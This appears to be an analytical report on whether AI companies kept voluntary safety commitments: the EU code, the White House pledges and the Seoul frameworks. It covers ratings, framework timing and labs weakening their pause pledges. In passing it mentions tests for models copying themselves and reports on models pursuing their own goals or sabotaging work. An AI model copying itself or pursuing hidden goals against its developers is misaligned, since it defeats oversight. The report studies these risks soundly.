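Scores differed more by who wrote a company's report than by whether the company had signed. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers had to write averaged 25. Five of the seven full EU signatories wrote their own, compared with two of the six companies that weren't full signatories. Signatories lead by 8 points among companies that wrote their own reports and by 10.5 among those that didn't. Accounting for who wrote the report therefore removes around half of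 the 18.9-point gap, though willingness to fill in a long questionnaire may be part of what makes a company transparent.

Eight companies appear in both indexes. The four that fully signed the EU code average 35.0 on transparency, and the other four average 25.8. Counting xAI as a signatory reduces the gap to one point. The gap between Seoul signatories and non-signatories is about two points.

Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three on both indexes, among the companies that both cover. The size of their lead differs between the indexes, most of all over DeepSeek. OpenAI's score is nearly five times DeepSeek's on the safety index, but on the transparency index OpenAI scores 35 and DeepSeek 32.

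The reason is that the questions cover both how a company builds a model and what dangers the model poses, and a company can be open about one and silent about the other. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and publishes technical details about them. It earned 44% of the points on computing power and 75% of those on basic information about the model, while OpenAI earned none on either. OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risks, compared with DeepSeek's 20%, and 71% of those on monitoring a model after its release, where DeepSeek earned none.

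Ten of the transparency index's 100 questions are about a model's risks and what the company did to reduce them. Among the eight companies in both indexes, the four full EU signatories average 4.5 out of 10 on these questions, and the other four average 0.75. Anthropic and OpenAI got seven points each, Google three and Mistral one. These results are similar to those in the safety index.

Most of this information dates from before the EU code existed, so the future signatories were probably ahead on safety disclosure before they signed. That is what we would expect if signing mainly reflects what a company already does. It is some of the best evidence in either rating on the code's effect, though it doesn't rule out that the code has changed something since.

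A third rating offers a narrow check on Meta. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for choosing language models for the German public sector, includes scores for 39 models on 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. Two of Meta's Llama models scored 31 out of 42, level with models from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, which all signed the EU code. Only two models scored higher, both from the Swiss AI project, and the developers of the better one, which scored 38, built it with the Act in mind. The tied models are free to download and are not the companies' flagships, and Meta released its two in 2024, before the code existed. Still, the scores show that a company can decline the EU code and document some of its models as well as signatories do.

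### The case against the ratings

Critics can fairly object that the Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as rating companies. One of its indicators is whether companies endorsed a statement, organised by the institute in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. Another is whether they answered the institute's survey. Companies also get credit when their leaders talk publicly about catastrophic risks. Some of the reviewers have strong views too. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment on the institute's website.

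A developer that tests its models carefully but considers talk of catastrophe overblown would lose marks for its opinions. This could matter a great deal for Mistral, but it makes little difference to the comparison between signatories and others. The EU gap is 1.1 points across the three domains least exposed to this objection: risk assessment, current harms, and governance and accountability. Mistral got an F in all three.

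The overall scores also look more precise than they are. Z.ai scores 0.88 and Alibaba 0.87, a difference that means nothing when a handful of people have graded by judgement. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's score. The transparency index is easier to check, since anyone can look up why a company did or didn't get a point. However, one of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the EU code, as the paper discloses.

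The ratings rely on many of the same public documents, so agreement between them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The Future of Life Institute also took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings, and used evidence SaferAI had collected. If a company's documents make it look safer than it is, every rating based on them will probably be too high.

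Ratings can also lead companies to disclose more. In 2023 companies promised the White House that they would protect their model weights, but 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their precautions. Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their own project, which led some companies to publish this information for the first time. A better score after signing may therefore result from the rating process itself.

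## Did companies do what they promised the White House in 2023?

By the end of 2024, the average signatory of the White House commitments had published evidence of keeping about half of what it had promised. Scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. These figures come from the first comprehensive check of the commitments, by Wang and colleagues, who relied entirely on what companies had published about themselves.

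### From a promise to a score

The White House text lists eight promises without explaining what would count as keeping them. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the commitments. A company got a point for each indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. It got zero if the documents fell short or the search found nothing. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count.

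For example, one sentence in the seventh promise, on societal risks, became four indicators. It commits companies to "empowering trust and safety teams", advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. To pass the first indicator, a company had to name a trust and safety team (the staff who deal with abuse of its products) and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

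Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, passed. Google's trust and safety team reviews products before they launch, and Inflection had authorised its team to use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI failed because Wang and colleagues found no document mentioning a trust and safety team, although it had a Safety and Security Committee. The result therefore depends at least partly on what a company calls its staff.

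Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four members of the group discussed the rest. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is not very high. The scorers initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little.

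### Which companies scored well

The Frontier Model Forum in this table is an industry association for AI safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

| Company | Signed | Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | 73.3% |
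| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | 66.7% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | 50.0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | No | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | 40.0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | 36.7% |
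| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | 13.3% |

The published text lists Palantir and Scale AI at 36.7% each, which must be a mistake. In the indicator-by-indicator results, Palantir scores 14 out of 30 points, or 46.7%, and Scale AI scores 40.0%. Only these scores produce the 44.6% average that Wang and colleagues report for the September group. Adobe's score of 36.7% is correct, though it is well below that average.

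Forum members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The July group, which averaged 69.0%, consists of the Forum's six members plus Inflection, so this is nearly the same comparison as the one between the July and September groups. Inflection scored below the September average, which is some evidence against the idea that signing early made companies more diligent, though it is only one company. The Forum's members also include the biggest and most advanced AI developers, so the scores can't show whether the difference comes from early signing, size, money or being at the frontier.

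Part of the Forum members' lead comes from the scoring method. Wang and colleagues counted Forum membership as both sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Those two indicators account for up to 6.7 percentage points of each member's score, compared with a gap of almost 34 points.

The two groups also signed slightly different texts. The promises about particular models originally covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. When the September group joined, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best one. Without that change, a company like Salesforce would have promised almost nothing about its models.

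### The missing evidence on model weights

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. They had agreed to treat the weights as core intellectual property (Davis Wright Tremaine, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). Wang and colleagues looked for cybersecurity measures specific to the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, and Google and Amazon each got one. Only Anthropic mentioned an insider threat programme.

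The average for this promise is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which got all three of its possible points by default because, to the researchers' knowledge, it did not develop frontier models. Without Palantir's points, the five companies above earned eight of the 48 possible points (three for each of 16 companies), or 16.7%. With them, the total is 11 points, or 22.9%. Ten companies therefore scored zero, although the paper says eleven. The lower average is more useful because it counts only points for which companies provided some evidence.

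A company that scored zero here may still have protected its models. IBM sells security services to its clients but does not clearly say that it used them when training its own models. Cohere says it limits access to its cloud infrastructure, which the researchers reasonably did not count as limiting access to weights. Companies also have a better excuse for silence about security than about most things, because disclosure can help thieves. But each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed a little more without that risk.

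The ten technology companies probably all did something to stop people stealing their models, but outsiders had no way of knowing whether it was enough.

### Free points and harsh zeros

Companies scored highest on the promise to help people identify AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92.2%. But eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce sound or images, and Wang and colleagues still gave each of them all four points. Those eight companies received more than half of the points awarded for this promise.

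Leaving it out lowers the overall average from 53% to 47%. It also widens the July group's lead from 24 points to 28, because six of the eight September companies got the free points, compared with two of the seven July companies. The free points therefore inflate the overall average but don't explain the gap between the groups.

Every company also got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and another for describing what its model could do, which most would have done anyway to sell it.

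Other scoring decisions were harsh. Wang and colleagues note that Salesforce had carried out 19 internal red-teaming exercises, but it got no point for them because its documents did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

The score for outside reporting of flaws, 34.4%, is probably too low. The White House text let companies either set up new rewards for people who find flaws or add AI to an existing reward programme. Wang and colleagues scored these options separately, so Google, Amazon and Adobe each got half marks for doing one. Eight of the 16 signatories did at least one and the other eight scored zero, so half kept this promise if either option was enough.

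A bigger limitation is that a company couldn't lose a point it had earned, whatever else it did. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a child safety organisation, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Wang and colleagues say that Meta's end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms, but they chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other behaviour worked against the promise. That is a defensible way to score such a vague promise, but it means a company can score highly while breaking the promise in practice.

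The method fits only the public reporting promise well. Companies had promised to publish reports on their models' abilities, limits, proper and improper uses, safety tests and societal risks, so a company that didn't publish one broke its promise. Anthropic got all seven points. Google, Amazon, IBM and Nvidia got six, OpenAI and Cohere five, Adobe and Palantir three, and Apple one. IBM and Nvidia, which signed in September and are outside the Forum, scored higher than OpenAI.

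The scores depend on the standard used. IBM, Nvidia and Cohere had all published some safety testing, but they got no point for safety evaluations because that testing did not cover severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons. That may be a sensible omission for a company whose models are far from the frontier.

### Why the scores can't show an effect of signing

Wang and colleagues did not score non-signatories, so the signatories' average of 53% could be much better than the rest of the industry's or no better. They could have applied most of the 30 indicators to Mistral or xAI.

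The paper also did not separate what companies did before signing from what they did afterwards, so a company could earn points for work it had finished before making any commitment. The search covered company actions since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed. The paper's references include two Meta pages from 2022, one on climate change and one on AI education.

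*AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an account of the original announcement, suggested that the companies might already be following most of the guidelines. If so, much of the score reflects a selection effect, because the companies promised to do what they were already doing.

Some of the credited actions clearly came after the 2023 promises. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, and they were the only two companies to get the point for sharing information with government. This is a real change in conduct and fits what they had promised, but the scores don't show whether they would have done it without the promise.

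### What companies and critics said in 2024

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and all except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, there was evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, public reporting and rewards for finding flaws. Merve Hickok, a lecturer at the University of Michigan School of Information, saw some good practices in how companies treated their own products but thought the companies were nowhere near good enough on governance or protecting rights.

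In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published the same month, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety work, said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward programmes that excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. These programmes arguably still complied because the White House wording was so loose.

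Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks here, saying that it had expanded the programme to include model issues. They cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the programme, so a policy change after Stein-Perlman's criticism does not explain the disagreement. At least one side seems to have misread what the programme covered, and OpenAI's score may be a point or two too high.

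The two accounts agree more closely on testing. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, a possible precursor to self-copying. Wang and colleagues later found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming across all the risks on the White House list. Some companies fairly clearly did less testing than they had promised, or at least could not show that they had done it.

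Transformer also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o in one week. An OpenAI whistleblower told the *Post* that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. None of this could affect OpenAI's score, because Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and judged its red-teaming from documents about a later model, o1. OpenAI's full three points for red-teaming are good evidence that it tested o1 and wrote about the tests, but little evidence of how it behaves when a launch date is close.

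By November 2024, American developers said they were working to fulfil the commitments (Miller, 2024, *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*). Meanwhile, former employees and board members of those companies were warning lawmakers.

Half of the 16 signatories had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues did not always accept these accounts. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and looked for more than that when assessing information sharing. Salesforce pointed to its reward programme for finding security flaws, but had not said that the programme covered its AI systems.

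### After the change of administration

The evidence behind the scores ends on 31 December 2024, three weeks before President Biden left office. The new administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' promises were separate from the order and, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody undid them. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, so the promises lost their sponsor when it left office.

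People of Color in Tech reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website (*Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025). The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, had spotted the change. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company still intended to honour the commitments.

Anthropic still publishes a page on its voluntary commitments, which Wang and colleagues praised as an example for other companies. In the July 2026 version, notes under each group of practices list the related commitments. These include the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse, but not the 2023 White House commitments. Most of the practices are still on the page, including outside testing, rewards for finding flaws, system cards and access for the US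 government body that succeeded the AI Safety Institute.

It is also less clear now whether the promises are still in force. They were due to lapse once regulation covered substantially the same issues, and some regulation now does. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second safety framework to comply with SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, and other rules. That framework overlaps with the 2023 promises on severe risks, the protection of model weights and the handling of safety incidents. If Anthropic is still protecting its weights in 2026, the reason could be its 2023 promise, the Californian law or its commercial interest in preventing theft.

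## Did the Seoul commitments lead companies to publish safety frameworks?

The Seoul commitments probably led about half of the signatories that didn't already have a safety framework to publish one. Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, and three of them already had a framework. Seven of the other thirteen had published one by March 2025, mostly in the days around the deadline.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework allows the best before-and-after test in any of the codes, because it had a deadline and anyone can see whether a company kept it. The test covers only disclosure. In AGORA's copy of the text, the companies agree to show how they have met the commitments by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit", which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

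### Who published, and when

Most of the dates below come from METR's list of frameworks. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, a March 2026 copy of that list, has exact dates for Meta and Microsoft. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) has the month for Magic.

| First framework | Company | Position on Seoul at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Signed in May 2024 |
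| December 2023 | OpenAI | Signed in May 2024 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google signed the same month |
| July 2024 | Magic | Not a signatory until February 2025 |
| July 2024 to January 2025, probably | Naver | Signatory |
| 3 February 2025 | Meta | Signatory |
| 3 to 8 February 2025, probably | G42, Cohere | Signatories |
| 8 February 2025 | Microsoft | Signatory |
| February 2025, probably | Amazon, xAI | Signatories |
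| February or March 2025 | Nvidia | Joined on 7 February 2025 |

The dates marked "probably" are inferred from the order in which METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies, which matches the order of publication wherever dates can be checked. A METR post dated 8 February 2025 also lists Amazon, G42 and xAI, although METR may have added names later.

Four counts show how the total changed:

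| Date | Companies with a framework | Original 16 signatories with one |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 3 | 3 |
| September 2024 | 4 | 3 |
| March 2025 | 12 | 10 |
| December 2025 | 12 | 10 |

The first count is from METR, the second from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, and the last two from METR (2025) and its December update. The September count leaves out Naver, which may have published its framework by then.

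Almost no signatories published a framework after the deadline. Nvidia may have missed it by a few weeks, but it had joined only three days before the deadline. Every signatory that had no framework by March 2025 still had none in December 2025. No company beyond the first twelve appears to have published one by December 2026, though a small company's document could easily go unnoticed.

### The signatories that published nothing

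Eight of the twenty signatories are missing from METR's count. Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are borderline. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR calls these "similar documents" but doesn't count them as frameworks for severe risks. A generous count that included both would be 14 out of 20.

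Some of these companies could argue that they had no models that required a framework, because the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That argument is reasonable for Samsung but weaker for Mistral, since Cohere and G42 were hardly closer to the frontier and published frameworks anyway.

By 2026 the excuse was much less convincing. Mistral and Z.ai still had not published frameworks when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June. In August Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.3 rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. In October Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, which it said ranked among the world's top five models on an independent index of cybersecurity ability. The Seoul frameworks were meant for models this good at finding security flaws.

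Both companies did take precautions. Mistral held back its model's weights for a few weeks while cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities tested the model. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, citing safety. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given that reason for a delay before. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

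So two companies that broke a promise about disclosure were still doing some of what a framework is supposed to require. But without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell what test result would have led Mistral to withhold the weights. Mistral announced that it would release them by the end of the month while testing was still under way.

Mistral may also have given the AI Office an unpublished framework under the EU code. That would not satisfy the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish their frameworks.

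### Did companies publish without signing?

Magic published its framework in July 2024, seven months before it joined the commitments, so signing can't have been the cause. Signatories did no better than non-signatories in those first months. Of the thirteen that had no framework when they signed, only Naver seems to have published one by the end of January 2025. If signing had an effect, it came only around the deadline.

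Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed the Seoul commitments, and neither had a safety framework in June 2026. This is little evidence that signing had an effect, because the three Chinese companies that did sign had not published a framework either, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* pointed out in November 2025. Outside China, 12 of the 17 signatories published one.

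Being Chinese evidently affected whether a company published a framework more than signing did. One likely reason is that Chinese developers take their rules from the Chinese government, and the Chinese commitments that DeepSeek and Alibaba signed do not include a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek alike for deferring to government guidance instead of developing their own safety strategies.

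Outside China there is nobody left to compare. All six American and European developers in the institute's index signed the Seoul commitments.

### Why did so many frameworks appear in February 2025?

The case for an effect therefore rests on timing. Companies published five frameworks in the seventeen months from September 2023 to January 2025, then seven in February and March 2025, and none in the rest of 2025. Google DeepMind also released the second version of its framework in February 2025.

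That is far too neat to be a coincidence, but the promise isn't the only possible explanation.

Companies may have published frameworks because other companies did. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have a framework, compared with four of the ten original signatories outside it. Wang and colleagues note that the Forum published reports, including guidance on frameworks, partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments. However, the Forum described frameworks as the core of the Seoul commitments, so some of this imitation was a way of keeping those commitments.

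Imitation also doesn't explain the date well. Anthropic had published its framework seventeen months earlier, and Microsoft could hardly have written one from scratch in the five days after Meta published its own. It is more likely that some companies had drafts ready and were waiting to see whether the others would publish.

Companies had good reason to expect that European regulators would want a safety framework, because the EU was already drafting its code of practice. Early versions came out in November and December 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the final code did not appear until July 2025, and nothing in EU law required companies to publish a framework by February 2025.

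The list of companies that published also suggests that European law was not the main reason. Mistral, which is French, had more cause than almost any other company to prepare for that law, but it did not publish a framework. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates had much less cause, and both published one. Meta published a framework and then refused to sign the EU code.

The possibility that companies were already planning to publish frameworks is harder to dismiss. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* mentions a review of what companies had said about safety frameworks before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, so some were already considering the subject well before Seoul.

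Even the three frameworks published before the Seoul commitments may not show what companies would have done without them. Google DeepMind published its first framework in the same month as the summit, perhaps because Google knew what it was about to sign. Researchers studying the IMF's Article VIII argued over the same problem.

A deadline can also delay publication. A company with a finished draft in October 2024 might have held it until February, when ministers and journalists would be paying attention. In that case, the Seoul commitments would have changed only the publication date.

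The commitments probably affected some companies more than others. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI would most likely have published frameworks by 2026 anyway, because laws in California and the EU now call for them, though the promise may have brought publication forward by a year or so. It is harder to think of anything else that would have made Cohere, G42 and Naver publish. Six of the thirteen companies that still had to publish a framework never did, which is a poor result given that a single document would have fulfilled the promise.

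### How good are the frameworks?

Days after the deadline, Tyler Johnston's watchdog group, The Midas Project (2025), published the first systematic grades of the sixteen original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Anthropic got the top grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. Ten companies had failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitments, including Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks.

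*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, summarizes the tracker's results as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. "Fully met" is too generous, because those six companies' frameworks scored no higher than a B−. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

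METR's December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks covers nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights and conditions for halting a release. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine. Amazon's has eight, Magic's seven, xAI's six, Naver's and Nvidia's five each, and Cohere's four.

This comparison favours the oldest frameworks, because METR originally based its list of elements on what Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's had in common. It still shows that Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimated risk, so this doesn't necessarily break the commitments. But Cohere's framework is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. These are serious matters for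 a company that sells AI to businesses, but they are very different from the biological weapons and loss of control that most of the other frameworks cover.

A framework can include an element but give it little substance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

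All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Most scored close to zero on looking for unforeseen dangers. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

Much of the wording in the frameworks leaves companies free to do as they like. In a passage that METR quotes, xAI describes the thresholds and procedures it "may utilize". Magic promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying advanced coding models, so nobody could judge the tests when its framework came out. Stelling and colleagues found such phrasing throughout the frameworks, especially around big decisions like whether to pause development.

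Stelling and colleagues, who held a two-year-old practice to the standards of nuclear power, accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they also calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on governance, where such a company would score 75% against a median of 20%. Immaturity is a weak excuse for that gap, because appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough.

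These scores measure whether a company has made a commitment in writing, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. Some companies have also weakened their frameworks since publishing them.

The Future of Life Institute's grades from July 2026 suggest that the frameworks Seoul is most likely to have caused are the weaker ones. Five companies in its index have a framework, and their grades fall in the same order as their first publication dates:

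| Company | First framework | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | B− |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | C |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | C− |
| xAI | February 2025 | D |

Practice could explain part of this, since METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's framework since 2023. But there could also be a selection effect, because a company that writes a framework before promising to is likely to take the work more seriously.

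xAI's D is only one step above the D− that Z.ai and Alibaba received without publishing a framework at all. Reviewers gave those two some credit for having dedicated safety teams. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because its framework does not give anyone clear authority to act on them.

Companies also take time to implement the frameworks they publish. The institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as substantially implemented, and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. Its assessment of Anthropic relies on the company's own account. Meta's current framework commits it to publishing a specification of how its models should behave, followed by tests of whether they do. As of June 2026, Meta had not published the specification.

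## Have signatories kept the promise to stop when risks cannot be controlled?

No company that signed the Seoul commitments has publicly admitted going ahead with a model whose risks it could not control. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all loosened their own rules about when to stop, which makes it much easier to continue without breaking the promise.

The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Keeping this promise tests commitment better than publishing a document does, because a company that stops could lose months of sales and fall behind its competitors. The Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it can formally keep the promise by editing its framework to change them.

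### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause, eight months before the Seoul summit. Its policy set AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It said it could imagine substantially loosening these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing AI development towards catastrophe. In a footnote, it rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous.

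By May 2025 that had changed. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would first try interim safeguards. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training on any model at least as capable until the company's security was good enough. But a new kind of footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

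In the same version, Anthropic made a smaller change to the security standard for ASL-3, the level for models that could help amateurs build biological weapons. It no longer had to protect its model weights against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that such thefts hardly affected the risks in question. That may be right, but Anthropic eased the standard at about the time it had to meet it, since it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month.

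Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay development and deployment in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The table is based on version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

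| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Competitors have one or soon will, and it has strong evidence that all of them have contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches their safeguards |
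| Competitors have one or soon will, and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |
| It cannot tell how careful its competitors are | No promise to delay |

A company that is neither clearly ahead nor surrounded by careful rivals has not promised to stop, and Anthropic would probably be in that position. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and since April its policy has stated that it remains free to do so, as every company is with or without a framework.

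The delay clauses also leave out biological weapons, unless the model has transformed AI research as well. For those weapons, Anthropic promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. This is a real commitment about conduct, but it is to maintain safeguards that Anthropic already has.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. The company had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were out by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security, since a RAND report had called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently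 not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing easy requirements for the higher levels. To its credit, it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy. But it also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen when it dropped the promise.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached one of the thresholds, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks anyway.

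### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI changed its rules on 15 April 2025. Before that, according to Fortune (2025), it had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The change to the release rule is smaller than it sounds, because the earlier "medium" limit applied to the risk left after safeguards.

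That is still close to what OpenAI promised in Seoul, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) weakens the promise with a new clause on competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

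OpenAI also stopped treating political manipulation as a risk that could block a release, instead handling it through its terms of service and monitoring after launch. It said the update focused more sharply on the most important risks, and argued that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or taking other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the second version, published in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline for publishing such frameworks, the company added that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned, much as Anthropic did a year later, that one company's precautions do little for society if the others take none.

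In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk. But a model's risk counted as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise would no longer apply once a rival had a similar model. Meta has since replaced that framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that the new one covers a narrower set of risks, leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over releases.

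### What the reviewers concluded

In July 2026 the institute reported that all four companies had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally as models approached danger thresholds, some by making the pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The reviewers worried about a race to the bottom, since each company can now cite another's weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

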